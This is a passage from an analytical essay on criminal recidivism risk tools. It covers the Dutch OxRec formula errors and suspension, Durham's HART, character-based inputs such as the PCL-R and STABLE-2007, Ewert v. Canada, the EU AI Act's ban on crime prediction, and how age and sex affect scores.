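The inspectors read the program code and found that the probation service had applied OxRec incorrectly from the start. The software used the formula for prisoners on people who had not been in prison, and vice versa. According to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026), a Dutch news report, almost half of former prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34 percent of people given community service or probation supervision. The swap therefore made the estimates too high for people who had not been in prison and too low for those who had spent at least six months there. People with shorter stays got the right formula by accident, because the software misclassified them as never having been in prison. It also gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512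 instead of 0.571 for general reoffending and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, which the Swedish version had counted.

To measure the effect, the inspectors calculated the risk twice for each of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs, once correctly and once as the Dutch software did.

| Risk category from the Dutch software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
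|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The figures in this table are shares of possible combinations of characteristics. OxRec put about 21 percent of these combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending, which has been widely reported as 21 percent of people. Real people are not spread evenly across the combinations. A married woman of 60 with a high income, a drug problem and a long prison term counts as much as a type of client officers see every week.

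The inspectors found underestimates in 75 percent of combinations, but overestimates may well have been more common among actual clients, many of whom had never been in prison. The swap lowered the estimates for exactly those people who had spent at least six months in detention, and three of the four lengths of detention on the form are that long. A list of every combination gives each length equal space, so about three quarters of it describes such people, probably far more than their share of the real caseload.

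The inspectors' second main finding concerned discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts such inputs only under certain conditions, including that they substantially improve the tool, that there is no reasonable alternative and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The probation service had not compared OxRec with a version that left out neighbourhood and income, so it could not meet these conditions. The service had removed migration background as an input before the launch, but the inspectors thought this did not deal with indirect discrimination.

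The probation service had been aware of the criticism since 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The service replied that the score had "minimal impact" and changed estimates by an average of 0 to 2 percent. Such a small effect makes the input less harmful but also hard to justify, because the tool can hardly need it. The minister at the time responded instead that the score selects people by socioeconomic status, not ethnicity. By Starr's standard this is no defence, since she objects to treating people as more dangerous because they are poor. The Dutch dispute has mostly been about whether poverty stands in for ethnicity, and much less about whether a court may take poverty into account at all.

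### Fazel's reply and the government's

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputed several findings in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). He said the errors were in the local software and the original developers had no part in them. He also denied that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, saying his team had revised it for the Dutch population and published the results. The team did use Dutch data to correct the average, but the inspectors are right that the weights are still Swedish.

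Fazel also said the inspectors had exaggerated the effect of the errors. In his simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1 percent. He expected little harm from leaving out severe mental illness, because no more than 3 percent of people in comparable samples have it. This is a fair criticism of the inspectors' method, because their list of combinations apparently included the omitted inputs. If so, about half of the combinations describe people with a severe mental illness.

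But the average error can be small even when individual errors are large, if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the inspectors' simulation, the underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and the overestimates 6.2. The typical error was about 5 points in either direction, but the estimates were only about 2 points too low on average. Fazel's figure therefore does not show that few people were in the wrong category. Recalculating actual clients' scores would give a better answer than either simulation.

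It is also unclear how often a wrong score changed the advice. Officers' final judgements matched OxRec in 78 percent of cases, but officers might have reached the same judgements without it. There is some reason for concern, because the software displayed the OxRec result just before prompting officers for their own judgement. A training podcast told officers that their judgement alone was as reliable as tossing a coin.

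On 12 February 2026, the day the inspectors published their report, the state secretary announced in a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026) that the probation service was suspending OxRec immediately. The service had already corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025. It would now check the rest of the software and investigate the two disputed inputs, and it intended to bring the tool back once it had made the improvements. The state secretary regretted the errors but said that nobody could now establish whether they had changed any advice or sentence.

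On 4 March, a new state secretary answered further questions from a member of the Dutch lower house who worried that fear of discrimination would weaken the tool (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). The state secretary agreed that neighbourhood, income and education are associated with reoffending and that ignoring them could make estimates less realistic. The service would remove an input only if it led to an unjustified distinction between people. The state secretary also said that nobody had demonstrably received a harsher punishment because of the algorithm, but this offers little reassurance because the government had already said that the effects of the errors could not be reconstructed.

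The Algorithm Register listed OxRec as "in use" in December 2025. By 16 February 2026 its status was "in development", and the probation service was repeating the Dutch validation. The ministry expected to report to parliament on the improvements in the autumn of 2026.

While OxRec is suspended, officers still estimate the risk of reoffending, using the RISC and a colleague's review, and they ask about work, money, housing and family as before. These facts therefore remain part of the advice, but without OxRec's formula it is harder for an outsider to see how much each one counts. As defenders of such tools argue when comparing them with judges, a tool with a questionable weight for income can at least be tested and corrected. This helps little if nobody does the testing, as in the Netherlands, where the formulas stayed swapped for more than seven years.

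### Postcodes in Durham

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, used area inputs in a different kind of tool, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). Kent and colleagues recount that the force developed HART with the University of Cambridge and used it from 2018 to 2021. The tool sorted people into low, moderate and high risk using a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the results of many decision trees. Most of its 34 inputs concerned past offending, but two were based on the suspect's home postcode.

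A postcode is a coarse measure of a person because everyone in the area gets the same value, including a pensioner who has lived there for decades without any contact with the police. In a random forest, a postcode also has no single weight that a critic could look up. It may matter for a young man with one arrest and make no difference for an older man with ten, so an outsider would have to run the model to find out how living in a given street affects a suspect's predicted risk.

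Marion Oswald and colleagues, some of whom had worked on HART, acknowledged in 2018 that its use of postcodes could create a feedback loop. If police concentrated on the areas that the tool rated as risky, they would make more arrests there. Developers would then use those arrests to build the next version, which would rate the same areas as even riskier. The loop depends on police sending patrols to high-scoring areas. HART had a narrower purpose, so the danger was smaller than for a tool that directs patrols.

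HART helped officers decide which suspects could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that allowed people rated as moderate risk to avoid prosecution. A suspect whose postcode raised his rating from moderate to high could therefore be excluded, whereas defenders of social inputs say that they direct help to those who need it. The designers also chose to accept more overestimates of risk ("cautious errors") in order to have fewer "dangerous errors", in which the tool rates a dangerous person as low risk. That choice may be reasonable for public safety, but it made such exclusions more likely.

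Removing the postcodes would not necessarily have ended their influence. Kent and colleagues warn that a complex model can recover a deleted fact from the remaining inputs, citing HART as an example. Durham stopped using the tool in 2021, apparently because of the resources needed to keep refining the model to meet ethical and legal standards.

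## Personality traits, attitudes and mental disorder as inputs

Some tools also consider personality traits such as impulsiveness and callousness, attitudes towards crime and the law, or psychiatric diagnoses. An assessor can look up a conviction or a postcode, but has to judge whether a person feels remorse or rely on that person's own answer.

### The eight risk factors

Most of these inputs come from the work of two Canadian psychologists, Donald Andrews and James Bonta, who also designed the LSI-R. They developed their risk-need-responsivity model in the 1980s and first set it out formally in 1990, according to Public Safety Canada's *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (2007). The risk principle is that criminal behaviour is predictable and that treatment should focus on higher-risk people. The need principle is that treatment should address "criminogenic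 needs", the changeable characteristics associated with reoffending. The responsivity principle concerns how to deliver treatment so that people learn from it.

The model has eight central risk factors:

| Risk factor | What an assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Criminal history | Early, frequent and varied offending |
| Antisocial personality | Impulsiveness, aggression, callousness |
| Antisocial attitudes | Beliefs that excuse crime, hostility to the law |
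| Antisocial associates | Friends who offend |
| Family and marriage | Conflict, weak ties |
| School and work | Poor performance, little commitment |
| Leisure | Few interests outside crime |
| Substance misuse | Problems with alcohol or drugs |

Andrews and Bonta consider the first four the strongest predictors. They leave mental disorder out of the eight because they think it is only weakly related to crime, but some tools, including OxRec, count it.

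The model is meant to guide treatment. In *Rehabilitating Criminal Justice Policy and Practice*, Andrews and Bonta argue that decades of harsher punishment failed to reduce reoffending and that rehabilitation is better. But their risk factors have also reached sentencing. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), a guide to using COMPAS in pre-sentence reports, lists antisocial thinking and antisocial personality among the most common needs, and drug use and education among the lesser ones. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a defendant's antisocial attitudes is using the model for nearly the opposite of its purpose.

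### How assessors measure character

COMPAS relies partly on what people say about themselves. One statement it uses, "A hungry person has a right to steal", also appears in *Interview Questions*, a form from Livingston County, New York, with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". According to the form's instructions, there are no right or wrong answers, but in COMPAS, agreeing raises the score on a scale of criminal attitudes. That scale is separate from the recidivism scores, although a judge may see both in the same report.

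The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) relies on an expert's judgement. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare designed it to measure psychopathy, a personality disorder that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. An assessor reads the person's file, usually interviews him, and rates 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum total of 40. The conventional threshold for psychopathy is 30. Factor 1 of the checklist covers personality traits such as superficial charm and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers lifestyle and past conduct, including juvenile delinquency and the variety of the person's crimes. Experts widely use the checklist to predict violence, although Hare did not design it for that purpose.

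STABLE-2007 is for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch inspectors' report on OxRec, also describes this tool. A probation officer rates 13 changeable factors as 0, 1 or 2. They include impulsiveness, hostility, hostility towards women, lack of concern for others, loneliness, deviant sexual interests and cooperation with probation staff. A total of up to 3 is low, 4 to 11 is medium, and 12 or more is high.

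Dutch officers use STABLE-2007 to adjust the result of STATIC-99R, a ten-item tool that mostly covers age, criminal record and types of victim. A high STABLE-2007 score moves a man up one risk category, and a low score moves him down one. Suppose a man scores 3 on STATIC-99R, which puts him in the "low-moderate" category, and 11 on STABLE-2007. If the officer had rated his hostility as 2 instead of 1, the man would have scored 12 and moved up to "moderate-high". Officers have to make this adjustment themselves because the Dutch software does not calculate it.

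### Experts who lean towards their own side

When so much depends on judgement, two assessors may give the same person different scores. Researchers measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the assessors agree perfectly and close to 0 if their scores have almost nothing in common. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* collects figures for the PCL-R:

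| Who scored the same people | Agreement on the total score |
|---|---|
| Trained raters in the studies behind the manual | 0.89 |
| Different raters in Belgian prisons and hospitals | 0.42 |
| Opposing experts in American trials of sex offenders | 0.39 |

The trials in the last row decide whether a state may confine a sex offender in a secure hospital after his prison sentence ends. Prosecution experts gave the men an average of about 24 points, while defence experts gave the same men about 18. Lawyers might have caused that gap by hiring experts whose views suited them. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) reports an experiment by Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues that tested whether experts also lean towards the side that hires them.

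Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes a study in which researchers offered psychologists and psychiatrists free training in the PCL-R and STATIC-99R in return for scoring some case files later, at $100 a file. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back three weeks later. A retired lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and talked to each about the case for 15 minutes. Everyone then scored the same three files from real past cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four people guessed that the consultation was fake.

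On all three files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average. The largest difference between the two groups on either tool was 0.85 standard deviations. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 percent. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not explain the differences.

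The effect was smaller on STATIC-99R, which leaves less to judgement. But experts can also favour the side that hired them when they report a score. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* found that defence experts preferred to report five-year reoffending rates and rates from routine samples of offenders, while prosecution experts preferred ten-year rates and high-risk samples, which make the same score look more alarming.

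The experiment produced about half the gap found in the trials. The cases were different, so the comparison is rough, but the rest may come from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts or from experts' much longer contact with the side that pays them. A probation officer completing STABLE-2007 has no client to please, but assessors can disagree even without taking sides. Palo Alto University reports that among 558 men whom Texas evaluated for confinement after prison, differences between evaluators accounted for about 32 percent of the variation in PCL-R scores.

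Defenders of the PCL-R reply that these problems have remedies. Experts can score a file before learning which side hired them, check whether their scores differ by side, and report a range instead of a single number. Training also seems to help, since the Texas evaluators who had attended a PCL-R workshop differed less. Predicting violence matters as well as consistency. In one comparison, clinicians who interviewed people varied more in their scores than graduate students who only read the files, but the clinicians' scores predicted violence better. A rule that removed all judgement might therefore lose some useful information.

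### What character adds to the record

Even a reliable measure of character may add little to what a court can learn from the person's record. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's federal data, criminal history predicted new arrests much better than attitudes did. Karp (2023), who reviewed questionnaires, scoresheets and reports, argues that attitude items correlate only weakly with reoffending and that including them has made tools less accurate.

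Extra information can easily worsen a prediction when a tool simply counts points. Suppose a tool gives one point for each conviction and one for each attitude that excuses crime. A man with three convictions and no such attitudes gets 3 points, while a man with one conviction and three such attitudes gets 4. The tool ranks the second man as riskier even if convictions are a much better predictor than attitudes. Regression would reduce this problem by giving attitudes a smaller weight. With weights of 0.3 for a conviction and 0.1 for an attitude, the first man would score 0.9 and the second 0.6.

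The PCL-R appears to predict reoffending better than attitude questions do, but it partly measures criminal history. Assessors rate juvenile delinquency, varied offending and breaches of release conditions mostly from the person's record. These items belong to Factor 2, which predicts reoffending better than Factor 1 and produces more consistent ratings. Yet Factor 1 traits such as callousness influence judges and juries more than their predictive accuracy warrants. Some researchers therefore advise experts not to report Factor 1 scores without a compelling reason.

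Supporters of the risk-need-responsivity model can answer that traits and attitudes show where treatment should begin, even if they add little to a forecast. This defence works only if changing an attitude reduces crime, and Karp argues that nobody has shown attitude items to be causes of reoffending. A man may excuse theft because he has stolen, and changing his opinion might then not change his conduct. Even if the causal claim is right, treatment does not require a score, just as it does not for the social inputs.

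### Illness, temperament and candid answers

The problem of control is more serious for mental disorder than for temperament, since nobody chooses to become psychotic and treatment may fail through no fault of the patient. A serious illness can also make an offence less blameworthy, so giving someone a longer sentence because of it is open to the same objection as doing so because of drug dependence.

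The effect of a diagnosis on a score also depends on the comparison group. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a Canadian tool, adds points for a personality disorder and for a high PCL-R score but subtracts points for schizophrenia. Its developers studied men from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital, and those with schizophrenia were less violent after release than the others. This does not show that schizophrenia reduces violence in the general population.

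In some American states, a diagnosis can be a legal condition for detention. Kansas convicted Leroy Hendricks of child molestation in 1984. About ten years later, as he neared release, the state confined him under a new law on "sexually violent predators", which required a mental abnormality or personality disorder that made further sexual violence likely. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in 1997. Because such confinement has no fixed end, a few points on a personality test may matter far more than they would in a pretrial risk score.

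Attitude questions, like the COMPAS question about sweet-talking people, can also penalise people for answering candidly. The PCL-R partly avoids this because assessors check what a person says against his file. However, one of the symptoms they score is failure to accept responsibility for one's actions, so a prisoner who says he is innocent may get points for it even if he is telling the truth.

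Karp also objects that the First Amendment protects beliefs. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors should not have told a sentencing jury about a murderer's membership of a racist prison gang, because they had not connected his beliefs to anything the jury had to decide. Karp argues that most attitude questions have no connection to the defendant's offence either. A defender of the tools could answer that the beliefs are relevant to future danger, a possibility that *Dawson* left open, but the strength of that answer depends on the evidence that the attitudes predict crime.

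### *Ewert v. Canada*

Jeffrey Ewert brought the best-known legal challenge to these measures. He belongs to the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving two life sentences for a murder and an attempted murder in 1984. His Supreme Court of Canada case, *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), concerned five tools that the federal prison service used: the PCL-R, the VRAG, a related guide for sex offenders (SORAG), the Static-99, and a scale for planning sex-offender treatment (VRS-SO). Developers had built and tested all five mainly on non-Indigenous people.

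Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service acknowledged that it knew of no research confirming that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint, saying it was reviewing its tools. Two courts then rejected his case as premature because of that review. When the case came to trial, the judge found no evidence that the service had ever completed the research. The service knew how to investigate, because it had studied other tools for the same problem and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

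At the trial in 2015, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that cultural differences probably made the tools less accurate for Indigenous people. He could not say whether the bias was tolerable or profound. A 2013 study had suggested that the PCL-R predicted reoffending by Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid, but the judge gave her evidence little weight.

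The trial judge ruled for Ewert. An appeal court reversed the ruling because Ewert had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results. The Supreme Court disagreed with the appeal court by seven votes to two. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The majority held that this covers test scores, and that Ewert had to show only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check them, not that they were wrong. The service's 18 years of inaction despite credible doubts was enough to show this.

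The government argued that the duty covered only accurate record-keeping, and the two dissenting judges largely agreed. The majority answered that the tools are said to be useful because researchers can validate them. It also pointed out that an inaccurate tool may endanger the public by underestimating risk.

Researchers would validate the tools by checking whether Indigenous and other prisoners with the same score reoffend at the same rate. This check, like Skeem and Lowenkamp's test of the PCRA, could not detect bias from unequal policing.

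Ewert won less than many accounts of the case imply. All nine judges rejected his claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, because he had not proved that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or had no rational connection to public safety. The Court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not restore the trial judge's order against using the tools on him. It also overturned no decision about his security level or parole, and he would have to start new proceedings to challenge one. To keep using the tools, the service had to research them, and the results would determine what else it had to do.

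The Yellowhead Institute (2018), an Indigenous-led research centre, welcomed the ruling and said it recognised that the service's classifications may keep Indigenous people in prison longer and in worse conditions. In 2022 Canada's auditor general found that the service still placed Indigenous men in maximum security far more often than other prisoners, although the audit concerned a different tool, the Custody Rating Scale, and staff decisions to override it.

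The Netherlands has a similar gap. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* found no evidence that anyone had validated STABLE-2007 on Dutch offenders, though probation officers used it about 1,100 times a year. Under the reasoning in *Ewert*, an agency in this position could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody had proved the tool wrong.

### The ban in the EU AI Act

The European Union goes beyond requiring evidence and bans some predictions outright. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act prohibits using an AI system to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based "solely" on profiling or on the person's "personality traits and characteristics". The Act's stated reason is that people should be judged on what they actually do.

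The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret those terms broadly. Personality traits and characteristics include nationality, place of birth, address, number of children, debt and type of car, so they cover many of the social inputs as well as personality in the psychological sense. Profiling means any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, so almost every computerised risk assessment tool does it.

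The word "solely" is therefore the main limit on the ban. The Commission considers that an assessment can fall outside the ban if it also takes other things into account, provided that they are "real, substantial and meaningful". The Act also expressly exempts AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

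The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| Probably banned | Allowed under conditions |
|---|---|
| Police predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | A judge uses a tool at a pretrial detention hearing about a serious charge |
| Police rate children as future offenders because of a sibling's or friend's risk level | Officials use a tool to support a decision on early release, along with past offences and conduct in prison |

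Most recidivism tools are permitted because a charge or conviction already exists and an official makes the final assessment. The exemption does not fit them perfectly, since it refers to a person's involvement in a crime, which most naturally means one that has happened or is under way, while a recidivism tool forecasts a new one. The Commission still applies the exemption to pretrial detention, and the tool in its example can use income and employment.

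Tools that fall outside the ban still count as "high-risk" when authorities use them to predict offending. Their developers and users must meet requirements, including those on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that all the conditions for the ban must apply at once, which sets a high threshold.

OxRec's legal status depends heavily on how probation officers use it. The Dutch inspectors thought that at first sight it met the definition of a banned system, since it predicts crime by profiling. They classed it as high-risk instead because the probation officer's final assessment does not rest on profiling alone. But they also worried that officers might defer to the score too readily. If an officer merely copies the score, the legal basis for allowing the tool becomes very weak.

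The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most duties on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as criminal justice. Public authorities have longer to make existing systems comply, and the inspectors gave 2 August 2030 as the date for OxRec. But a significant change to a system's design can end that extra time, so the current revision of OxRec might make its duties apply sooner.

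### Whether a regression formula is AI

These rules apply only if the tool is an AI system. The Dutch probation service argued that OxRec was not one because it does not keep learning while in use. The inspectors replied that the Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment. The Act does require the system to infer from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. OxRec's developers had estimated its weights with Cox regression, a standard statistical method that the inspectors considered a form of machine learning.

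They reached the opposite conclusion about STATIC-99R and STABLE-2007, because people had devised the scoring rules. The odd result is that OxRec, which mostly counts facts such as age, detention and income, has to meet the high-risk requirements, while STABLE-2007, whose users rate a man's hostility and sexual interests, falls outside the Act and its ban on judging people by their personality.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), doubt that this distinction holds. The exception for rules made by people seems intended for simple software, such as a program that sorts customers by their purchases, whereas the sex-offence tools also rest on statistical research. They are also unsure whether OxRec is AI. Unlike a neural network, classical regression only estimates weights within a structure that a researcher has chosen,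 but so do some methods generally called machine learning, including one common in spam filters.

One way to distinguish classical statistics from machine learning is by purpose, since people use the first mainly to explain relationships and the second to predict new cases. By that test, OxRec looks like AI. The Commission seems to agree. Its guidelines cite OxRec as an example of a crime-prediction system, and it has told members of the European Parliament that the Act does not expressly exclude statistical methods.

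Bijlsma and colleagues see a problem with either reading. A broad one could extend the Act to ordinary statistics in education, lending and medicine, which lawmakers probably did not intend. A narrow one would leave out tools that affect people's liberty, in a field that the Act specifically lists as high-risk. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Even a broad reading would leave a loophole, because the Act covers only machine-based systems and an assessor can complete some of these tools on paper. A man's hostility rating would then fall outside the Act, even though it had the same effect on his supervision.

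## Age and sex as inputs

Age and sex are on the arrest record, so an assessor does not have to judge them, unlike hostility or remorse. Both predict offending well, but Jorgensen rules them out because nobody chooses them. Age poses a further difficulty because young people are more likely to reoffend but less to blame for what they did. However, a tool that ignores sex overstates the risk that women pose.

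### Why youth raises a score

Young people tend to be more impulsive and more easily led by friends, and they are less likely to have a career or family to lose. Most of those who offend commit fewer crimes as they grow older.

Many tools weight age heavily. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) compared the points an 18-year-old and an otherwise similar 50-year-old would get. On the federal PCRA, being 18 adds two points, the same as having three to six past arrests. On Virginia's sentencing worksheets for fraud and larceny, it adds 21 points, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15.

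Even these weights may make youth count for too little if the only aim is accurate prediction. A 2017 study by Monahan, Skeem and Lowenkamp, which Palo Alto University summarises, found that the PCRA still underestimated reoffending by younger people and overestimated it for older ones.

### How much of the COMPAS violence score is age

Because the COMPAS formula is secret, Stevenson and Slobogin had to estimate the influence of age from the scores. They used data on 4,020 defendants whom COMPAS had scored before trial in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica had obtained most of the data, and Stevenson and Slobogin added state prison records. The data included each defendant's violence score, age, current charge, juvenile record, number of past arrests, past imprisonment, race and sex.

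They measured how much of the variation in scores each fact explained, and age alone explained 57 percent. Guessing the overall average score for every defendant gives a typical error of 0.86 points. Guessing the average for each defendant's age cuts the typical error to about 0.56. The 57 percent is the resulting fall in squared errors, on which the usual measure, R², is based.

| Facts used | Variation in the violence score explained |
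|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Current charge and criminal history | About 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and number of past arrests | 68% |
| All seven facts | 72% |

The other six facts explain about 24 percent without age, and adding age raises that by 48 percentage points. Age matters less in the COMPAS score for reoffending of any kind, where it explains 27 percent on its own.

The 57 percent applies to differences in scores between defendants in one county, not to any individual's score. These defendants were between 18 and 83, and only 7 percent had been in a Florida prison. Age would probably explain less among prisoners, whose records vary more. Some of its apparent effect may also come from inputs missing from the data, such as employment, or age at first offence, which is bound to be low for an 18-year-old. Stevenson and Slobogin reply that young people get higher scores either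 way. They also report that 18-year-olds score twice as high on average as 40-year-olds, but that ratio is arbitrary because they had added five to every score to avoid negative numbers. Adding ten would have made it much smaller.

### Lower blame and higher risk

American law often treats youth as a reason for leniency. The U.S. Supreme Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18 in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) and mandatory life sentences without parole for such crimes in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), reasoning in both cases that juveniles are less culpable. According to *Michigan's High Court Is Charting a Course Against Punitive Excess* (2025), the highest courts of Washington, Massachusetts and Michigan have since extended protection from mandatory life without parole to people as old as 20. In *People v Eads* (2025), the Michigan Court of Appeals found a murder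 sentence invalid partly because the trial court had not treated the defendant's youth as mitigating. Michigan also includes COMPAS results in pre-sentence reports, so a judge there may have to treat a defendant's youth as mitigating even though it has raised the risk score in the report.

Because youth reduces blame but raises estimated risk, Morris's scheme, in which desert sets a range and risk decides the place within it, can give the less blameworthy person the longer sentence. Suppose a burglary merits two to four years for a 40-year-old man and one to three for a 20-year-old man. Both have two past convictions, so the invented formula from the first section puts the older man's risk at 20 percent and the younger man's at 35 percent. If the court gives low-risk people the bottom of the range and high-risk people the top, the older man serves two years and the younger man three. Without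 the addition for age, the younger man's risk would also be 20 percent, and he would serve one year.

Judges do not agree on whether youth should lengthen or shorten a sentence. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies in which older offenders received longer sentences than younger ones in 40 percent of the studies and shorter sentences in 57 percent.

Even a judge concerned only with public safety has reason to hesitate before giving a young person a long sentence. Average COMPAS violence scores fall most steeply between the ages of 18 and 30. A man who received ten extra years at 20 would serve much of that time after his risk had dropped.

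Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a court with several aims may treat youth as both lowering blame and raising risk. They object when youth ends up increasing blame, a mistake that is harder to see. They imagine James, an 18-year-old charged with possessing marijuana, who has a similar charge pending and has missed court once. Carl, who is 40, is charged with aggravated assault and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. COMPAS could plausibly give them the same violence score. A judge who sees only "high risk of violence" may take the label as a sign of bad character, which is fair to Carl but not to James.

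*Huckaby v. Florida* (1977), a case about mental illness, shows why this matters. The trial court accepted that a murderer's illness reduced his blame, but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was brutal. The Florida Supreme Court overturned the death sentence because the illness had caused the brutality, so it could not make him both less and more blameworthy.

Stevenson and Slobogin want reports to name the three inputs that contributed most to each person's score. James's judge would then see that age contributed most to James's score. Judges may not otherwise know this. In a survey of Virginia judges, only 29 percent were "very familiar" with their tool, though judges there have tended to be lenient towards young defendants. A report could also give the estimate with and without the addition for age, such as 35 and 20 percent for the young burglar, but the judge would still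 have to decide which figure to use.

### Whether the burden evens out over a lifetime

A defender of age as an input can reply that everyone's age changes, unlike their race or sex. A person who gets a stricter bail decision at 20 can expect a more lenient one at 50, so nobody is worse off over a whole lifetime. Similar reasoning makes higher car insurance premiums for young drivers easier to accept, since most of them will later pay the lower rate.

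But people drive for decades, while most appear in a criminal court rarely or never. Suppose two men with no convictions each commit one burglary in their lives, one at 20 and the other at 45. The invented formula gives the younger man a risk of 23 percent and the older man 12 percent. Each man is scored only once, so the difference between them never evens out over their lives.

The burden may also last, because a few months in jail at 20 can end someone's education or make them lose a first job. Tools that use age at first arrest, such as COMPAS, still count an early arrest when the person is 50.

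The lifetime argument does show that a rule about age, unlike one about race, does not single out a permanent class of people for worse treatment. American courts accordingly review age classifications much less strictly than those based on race or sex. Age is therefore less objectionable as an input, but this does not make up for the time a 20-year-old spends in jail.

### What happens when a tool ignores sex

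Men commit more violent crime than women. Criminologists attribute the difference variously to biology, upbringing and opportunity. A tool that leaves out sex can still reflect part of the difference, because men tend to have longer criminal records.

In a 2016 study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp followed 14,310 federal offenders with scores on the PCRA, which does not use sex. The PCRA ranked people well within each sex, but at the same score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. Among people in the "moderate" category, 52 percent of men and 37 percent of women reoffended.

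Women's average score was about a third of a standard deviation lower than men's, entirely because women had shorter criminal histories. The gap in scores understated the gap in arrests. The study covered only one tool and only federal offenders. Because it measured arrests, it would exaggerate the difference in offending if police were more willing to let women go than men.

The researchers' remedy is to read the scores differently for each sex. In a hypothetical example, a tool has two possible scores, and courts release 600 men and 200 women. Half of the men and half of the women have the higher score.

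| | Men who reoffended | Women who reoffended | Everyone who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score | 60 of 300 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 72 of 400 (18%) |
| Higher score | 150 of 300 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

If the tool uses one set of norms, it reports a risk of 45 percent for everyone with the higher score, which is 15 points too high for women and 5 points too low for men. The error is larger for women because the data include fewer of them, so the average is closer to the men's rate. With separate norms, the tool reports 50 percent for the men and 30 percent for the women. A court that detains people above 40 percent would detain all 100 of these women under the single set of norms and none of them under separate norms.

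"Norming" can also mean ranking each person against others of the same sex, which would not correct the error. In the example, a man and a woman with the higher score both rank in the top half for their sex, so a report that gave only this rank would put them in the same category, although his risk is 50 percent and hers is 30. Separate norms help only if the court sees the reoffending rate for people of the same sex with that score.

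### The American rule on sex classifications

In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma defended the law on road safety grounds, citing statistics that about 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 had been arrested for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women that age. The Court held that a law may treat the sexes differently only if doing so serves an important government aim and is substantially related to achieving it. The beer law failed the second requirement, and the Court wrote that equal protection could not be set aside on the basis of "statistically measured but loose-fitting generalities" about groups.

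Critics such as Starr conclude that a court may not use a man's sex to predict that he will reoffend. The Court rejected the beer statistics even though they showed an elevenfold difference between the sexes, far more than in the PCRA study.

Defenders of separate norms can answer that Oklahoma could have set one drinking age without misjudging any woman, whereas a tool with one set of norms overestimates women's risk, and a court may detain some of them as a result. Critics can reply that these women are treated just like men with the same record, which is what equal treatment ordinarily means. *Craig* does not settle whether accuracy for women justifies giving men a higher estimate.

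### *State v. Loomis*

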